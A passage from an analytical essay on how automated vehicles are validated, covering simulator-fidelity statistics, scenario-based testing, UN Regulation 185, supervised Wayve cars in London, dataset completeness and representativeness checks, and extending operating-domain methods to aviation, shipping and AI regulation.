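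They next run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and find 1,415 near-misses. After allowing for the tolerance, they can say with 90% confidence that the road rate lies between about 0.7% and 5.0%. This range is wider than the 2.1% to 4.7% that the original 500 road scenarios give at the same confidence with the same normal approximation, because the tolerance is large enough to cancel out the extra data. A smaller tolerance would help, but proving it takes more road tests. For crashes or deaths, the tolerance would have to be a tiny fraction of a percentage point, and they acknowledge that their approximation breaks down when failures are that rare.

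WMG's scheme in ISO/PAS 34506 compares what the sensors receive, while risk estimation fidelity compares how often the car fails. Two failure rates can match even when the failures differ, as the paper on risk estimation fidelity points out, so a developer would want both checks.

### Khastgir's best reply

The table assumes that testers divide their effort equally between logical scenarios and choose cases within each one in roughly the proportions found on the road. Khastgir recommends neither practice, and his algorithms look for parameter values that cause failure. If they raised the chance of exposing the fault from 10% to 50% per test, ten tests in each logical scenario would leave about 5 failures per million in the common situation, compared with 33 after random driving. He could also give more tests to common situations. ISO 34505, the standard for evaluating test cases, already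 includes frequency and criticality among its criteria (ISO, 2025).

That is a good defence of scenario-based testing as a way to find faults, except for faults in situations that nobody has written down. For those faults, d is zero no matter how good the algorithm is, but a car on the road may still encounter such a situation.

Khastgir has less to say about residual risk. He can point out that WMG never based the safety case on tests alone, and that Zhao and colleagues agree that testing alone cannot demonstrate the very high reliability required. They offer their statistics as a complement to existing methods. They also accept that scenario results can yield a risk estimate once testers know how often each scenario occurs. But those frequencies change with new roads and roadworks, and the only direct way to learn them is to observe a lot of ordinary traffic. So a method that Khastgir recommends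 as an alternative to counting miles needs road data to estimate risk.

### The UN regulation and in-service monitoring

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case and report on their vehicles after deployment, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises. At the forum's March session, the Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation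 No. 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object, according to the United Nations notice (2026), and the UN received the text only on 28 July.

In WMG's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Khastgir called the safety case and "continuous learning from deployments" the regulation's key features and a departure from traditional vehicle rules. He has a stake in the regulation, since he says his group worked on the text for eight years and WMG research informed it. The FIA, the international motoring federation, was more reserved. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. Because the rules set few fixed pass marks, manufacturers and approval authorities will probably make much of the decision about how much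 evidence is enough, and they will face Zhao and colleagues' question about when to stop.

### Supervised cars in London

Khastgir wants deployment to be slow. In WMG's *UK Government postpones fully self-driving vehicles to 2027* (2025), he supported the delay and cited recalls in the United States and China as signs that "we are still learning". He told the London Assembly in June 2026 that nobody should simply arrive in London and deploy the technology. Transport for London has since licensed some Wayve cars to carry Uber passengers with a trained driver on board. In a comment for WMG, Khastgir called this timely and responsible. He said its immediate value is the safety evidence it can generate, especially about pedestrians and cyclists, and that the lessons should shape any later driverless service.

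In a September comment for WMG (2026) he went further, saying that "meaningful learning ultimately comes from real‑world deployment." This is consistent with his view that the number of miles is "not a meaningful metric" if the cars are there to collect scenarios rather than accumulate a total. Engineers can turn a near-miss with a cyclist in Camden into a logical scenario, vary it in simulation and add it to the library. Data from the cars can also show how often each situation occurs, which Zhao and colleagues found missing, and where the simulator differs from the street.

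A small fleet could do this reasonably well. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 730,000 miles in a year. In that distance, a situation that arises once every 10,000 miles would come up about 73 times, often enough to learn something about it. The fleet would have only a 7% chance of meeting one that arises once every 10 million miles, so rare dangers would still need deliberate tests.

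The reconciliation is harder to maintain when somebody has to decide whether to remove the driver. Seventy-three near-misses are alarming in 10,000 miles and perhaps acceptable in 730,000, so the people monitoring the service must divide by distance or a similar measure. If the fleet had no injury crashes in its 730,000 miles, that would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 4 per million miles. That upper limit is higher than the rate for human drivers in Waymo's Phoenix comparison, and it would describe the car and its supervisor together. To estimate what the car would have done alone, engineers would have to replay each intervention in simulation, and the result would depend on how accurate the simulator was. In his comments on the London service, Khastgir sets no threshold for removing the driver.

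## Applying the method to machine learning, aircraft and ships

The Wayve cars that Transport for London has licensed learn to drive from examples. If a car running conventional software brakes too late for a pedestrian, an engineer can look for the faulty rule and correct it. An end-to-end learned system has no such rule, because one trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions. If its training examples contained few pedestrians at night, it may handle them badly and still pass a test that also contains few of them.

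Safety therefore depends partly on data. Ryan and McDermid point out that engineers use their description of the operating domain to shape data collection, testing and deployment. A condition left out of that description can be missing from all three. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 paper, treats gaps in datasets as a risk in their own right. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, lists nine properties that such data should have. Khastgir's group has concentrated on completeness, meaning that the data include all relevant kinds of condition, and representativeness, meaning that conditions appear in the data about as often as they do where the system is used.

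### Snow in London

WMG and Wayve developed a framework for checking both properties, called OASISS (ODD-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems). According to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), it came out of DriveSafeAI, a £1.9 million project, and Khastgir presented it to a UN working party. The university claims on its *Test Scenario* page that the project's methods will apply to every self-driving design that uses AI. That is plausible for OASISS, because assessors look at the data and where the system is used, and do not need to know how the software works. However, Wayve helped design a test that its own software would face.

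Assessors begin with completeness. The University of Warwick gives the example of a car not designed for snow that its developers want to run in London, where it occasionally snows. Snow is outside the car's ODD but inside the TOD, so the training and test data must include it. The car has to recognise snow and do something safe, such as pulling over, though it does not have to learn to drive through a blizzard. Testers need snowy scenarios to find out whether it responds safely.

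Assessors appear to give simple yes-or-no scores for scenario elements, their values and "micro-parameters", small details such as worn lane markings or reflective clothing. This is according to *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, a blog post by MATT3R, a company that sells driving data. With yes-or-no scoring, a test set with one snowy scenario gets the same score for snow as a set with a thousand.

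Assessors judge whether data are representative of a rainy area by checking whether they match the local distribution of rainfall over time. A representative dataset for London would contain plenty of drizzle and very little snow.

In the last step, the acceptability argument, the developer explains why the car is safe despite any gaps. A company with no data from snowy conditions might promise to suspend its service whenever snow is forecast. An assessor would want to know how often London gets snow that wasn't forecast, and what a car does if it already has a passenger. The university's announcement gives no minimum score for either check, so much depends on how strictly the assessor judges such arguments.

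The UN has not adopted the framework. WMG submitted it to GRVA, a UN working party, as a *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), and GRVA listed it under an agenda item on AI in vehicles. In January 2026 a separate UN group on AI was still working on definitions and a collection of use cases, according to GRVA's session report (2026). Canada's representative warned the experts not to consider regulation mature enough.

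### Measuring representativeness

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, turn representativeness into a number. They divide driving into categories and compare each category's share of the test suite, p, with its share of the TOD, q. One of their two measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

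D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … )

Suppose 80% of driving in a city is on dry roads and 20% on wet ones, while the suite is 60% dry and 40% wet. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the scenarios would have to change from wet to dry to match the city. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means the suite and the city share no conditions.

Testers can count the scenarios in the suite, but nobody knows the true shares in the TOD. The method estimates them by combining road observations with an initial guess, perhaps from experts or traffic statistics. The guess counts as much as n₀ observations. Because the right weight is uncertain, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues vary n₀ from 5 to 20 and report a range of distances. They count only conditions inside both the TOD and the ODD, so the London snow would not affect this score, and only the completeness check would reveal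 its absence.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use an example with five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), each with two values, which makes 32 categories. Real ODDs are much larger. Twenty factors with three values each would make about 3.5 billion categories, and the researchers accept that a practical version would have to model only the dependencies that matter.

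They generate 1,600 synthetic scenarios and deliberately include more bad weather, city streets, night driving, heavy traffic and low speeds than in their initial guess. The distances are between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they conclude the suite is highly representative.

That result is strange because they skewed the suite on purpose. Their weights raise the share of bad weather from 30% to about 38%. The total variation distance can't be smaller than the gap for any single condition, so the suite must be at least 0.08 from the initial guess, about 18 times the largest distance they report.

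The likely explanation is that they used the suite's own counts as the observations of the TOD. The paper gives no separate sample of real driving. If the suite supplied the observations, the estimated TOD would be a blend of 1,600 parts suite and n₀ parts guess, and the distance would be the gap between suite and guess multiplied by n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600). The reported distances follow that pattern closely:

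| Weight of the guess, n₀ | Reported distance | n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600) | Distance divided by fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00312 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00621 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.0031 | 0.00929 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.01235 | 0.37 |

This is an inference, and it does not explain every value. The value at 15 is slightly low, and the last column should be about 0.11 if the suite follows the stated weights. If the inference is right, the example mostly compares the suite with itself, so the small distances are not evidence that the suite resembles real driving.

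The formula itself is sound. With 1,600 separate road observations that matched the initial guess, it would give a distance of about 0.11 for the same suite, which fairly describes the weights' effect. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that suites and TOD estimates often come from the same limited data, and that this can conceal shared biases. The supervised London service could provide some independent observations. It has approval for up to 15 vehicles for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). A year would cover every season but might not include much snow.

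### Common conditions and rare people

One concern at the London Assembly hearing in June 2026 was that automated cars might detect some people, such as children or members of particular ethnic groups, less reliably than others. According to Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), Khastgir replied that regulators know about the problem and that representative training data are crucial. He also mentioned clothing and hairstyles. This account is a machine-written summary that elsewhere seems to confuse Wayve with Waymo, so it is a guide only to the gist of his evidence. His reported answer is consistent with WMG's 2023 report on automated transport, which recommends that an ODD record characteristics such as the skin colour and disabilities of the people a vehicle may meet.

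Matching test scenarios to real-world frequencies is a poor way to protect people who are rare in the data. Suppose a wheelchair user appears in one of every 2,000 driving situations in a city, and the car fails in 10% of those cases. A perfectly representative suite of 10,000 scenarios includes five wheelchair users, and the car has a 59% chance of passing all five. If testers include 200 instead, they will almost certainly find the fault.

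Total variation distance ranks the worse suite higher here. The suite with 200 wheelchair users is about 0.02 from the city's distribution, while a suite with none is only 0.0005 from it. A completeness check would catch the empty category, but if the check is scored yes or no, a suite with a single wheelchair user would pass.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recognise that developers have good reason to oversample dangerous conditions. But they also suggest refining a suite until the discrepancy falls to an acceptable level, which a developer could do by deleting difficult scenarios. It would be better to keep the skewed suite and correct for the skew with Zhao and colleagues' formula for failure per scenario, using the city's frequencies as the weights. The suite can then contain as many wheelchair users as the testers like. For estimating risk, a good estimate of the TOD therefore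 matters more than how closely the suite matches it.

### What good data cannot show

A test suite is a list of situations, and its scores for completeness and representativeness are the same for every car tested on it, even one that never brakes. So the University of Warwick goes too far when it writes that OASISS "will determine whether a self-driving system or product is safe enough" to operate. That decision also requires the car's test results and a definition of safe behaviour to judge them by, which OASISS does not supply.

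Good training data do not guarantee good driving either. Suppose pedestrians appear in a dataset as often as they do in London, and most of those in the road are on zebra crossings. A network may learn to rely on the stripes and miss a person crossing elsewhere, while another network trained on the same data might not. The categories are also coarse. "Urban, night, rain" includes both an empty street and one with an unlit cyclist, so a dataset can have the right share of rainy urban nights but no unlit cyclists.

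In a safety case, representativeness helps to justify the step from "the car failed in 1% of these scenarios" to "the car will fail in about 1% of scenarios in this city". That step requires test results, a trustworthy simulator, and test scenarios that resemble those in the city both within each category and between categories.

### One method for land, air and sea

Khastgir's group also wants to use the ODD outside road transport. In its 2023 report, WMG argues that developers of cars, aircraft and ships face the same basic questions of how to define, prove and communicate safety. An automated ship will meet different scenarios when docking in Tokyo, Singapore or Plymouth, just as a car will in London or Phoenix. A drone over a residential area has different problems from one in controlled airspace. In each case the developer can follow the same steps from ODD to safety case.

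The report grew out of a meeting of about 100 people in March 2022. WMG then set up working parties on the assurance framework, virtual testing and perceived safety, which met until February 2023. Most people at the early meetings were regulators, and developers and potential users joined later. About halfway through, participants noticed that operating a vehicle remotely raises similar problems to automating it, so WMG added a workshop on remote operation. The contributors included the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, the Port of Dover and Wayve. Their agreement is good evidence that people in the three industries recognise the same problems, but weaker evidence that the method works, because nobody tried it on an aircraft or a ship as part of the exercise.

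WMG recommends a common framework based on the ODD, a scheme for qualifying simulators, standard definitions, and coordination between government programmes. It also wants common principles for communicating safety, and independent organisations to do more of the communicating, since people distrust safety claims from anyone who stands to benefit. The report separates what the industries can share from what each must work out for itself:

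| | Shared by land, air and sea | Specific to each |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | How to define an ODD, and its top-level categories | Detailed attributes |
| Safe behaviour | How to turn existing rules into machine-readable ones | The rules themselves, such as the Highway Code or the collision regulations at sea |
| Acceptable risk | How to define "safe enough" | The thresholds |
| Simulation | How to qualify a simulator | How closely it must match reality, and some weather models |
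| Remote operation | Guiding principles | Standards and operator training |

WMG also includes standards for machine-learning safety among the things to share. But most of what transfers is procedure, and the hardest decisions are in the right-hand column. Even with a shared method for defining "safe enough", the CAA would still have to decide what accident rate to accept for an air taxi. WMG notes that the public has no existing safety record to compare with for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Waymo's comparison with human drivers has no obvious equivalent there.

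Leaving the ODD is also harder to handle in the air. A car can often pull over in unexpected rain, but a drone that meets too much wind has to keep flying in it until it can land. Its developers therefore need a wider margin between the stated wind limit and the wind the drone can actually withstand, or a better forecast.

WMG wants road and sea transport to share information about near misses, as airlines and aircraft manufacturers already do through regulators or independent agencies. Aviation's long experience with simulators is less useful, because the industry has used them mainly to train pilots and not to test automated systems.

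### Results in aviation and shipping

Aviation has made more visible progress than shipping. In 2024 BSI published the first version of Flex 1904, an ODD taxonomy for new kinds of aircraft that builds on BSI's earlier taxonomy for cars. The CAA began a project with WMG and industry on safety requirements for drones and electric vertical take-off aircraft. The Law Commission, which had reviewed the law on automated vehicles, opened a consultation on autonomous flight.

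Aviation regulators ask for the same two properties in data. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that the objectives of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, require developers to show that their data cover the combinations of conditions in the ODD and follow its prescribed distribution. Most research has dealt only with the first requirement, completeness, and the paper finds no existing process that fully meets both. This supports Khastgir's view that the problem is common to several industries, and it means the car industry cannot borrow a finished solution from aviation.

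In its 2024 progress report, WMG claims "widespread adoption" of the ODD concept across aviation and shipping, but the details for shipping are more modest. Lloyd's Register and the National Physical Laboratory held a workshop in Tokyo with members of MEGURI2040, Japan's main programme for automated ships, and a British delegation attended a summit in Singapore. WMG's plans for the following year still included steps an industry takes before it adopts a standard, such as building consensus on the ODD, aligning it with a related maritime concept called the operational envelope, and starting work on a maritime taxonomy.

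WMG held another cross-domain event in London that autumn, where Khastgir chaired a panel on engineering safety. Gopal (2024), in *Event focus*, reports that the question of where rail fits in came up in the discussion afterwards. The question is reasonable, since the "land" part of the programme has been almost entirely about roads.

### AI outside transport

In *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024) propose using the ODD beyond vehicles, to help AI systems comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act's high-risk category includes AI safety components in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. They combine the ODD with "behaviour competencies", another idea from automated driving, which describe what a system must be able to do. They want developers to apply both ideas throughout a system's life,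 from restrictions on use to the choice of datasets, and to use them when estimating residual risks.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), by other researchers, goes further and proposes ODDs for general multi-modal models, which handle several kinds of input such as text and images. It argues that without a defined domain, these models have too many possible applications to evaluate their safety in practice.

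The method should transfer well to some of these systems. For example, a developer of software that reads chest X-rays could list the scanner types, patient ages and diseases the software covers, then compare the test data with the patients at a particular hospital. If the hospital bought a new scanner, its staff would know that the old evidence might no longer apply.

A general chatbot is a much harder case. A developer can restrict it to questions on a topic such as train times, but users can type anything, and some will look for inputs that make it misbehave, whereas rain does not change in response to a car's weaknesses. The Act also requires fairness and transparency. An ODD can state where a recruitment system may operate, but that does not settle what counts as a fair decision there, while road vehicles at least have a highway code as a starting point.
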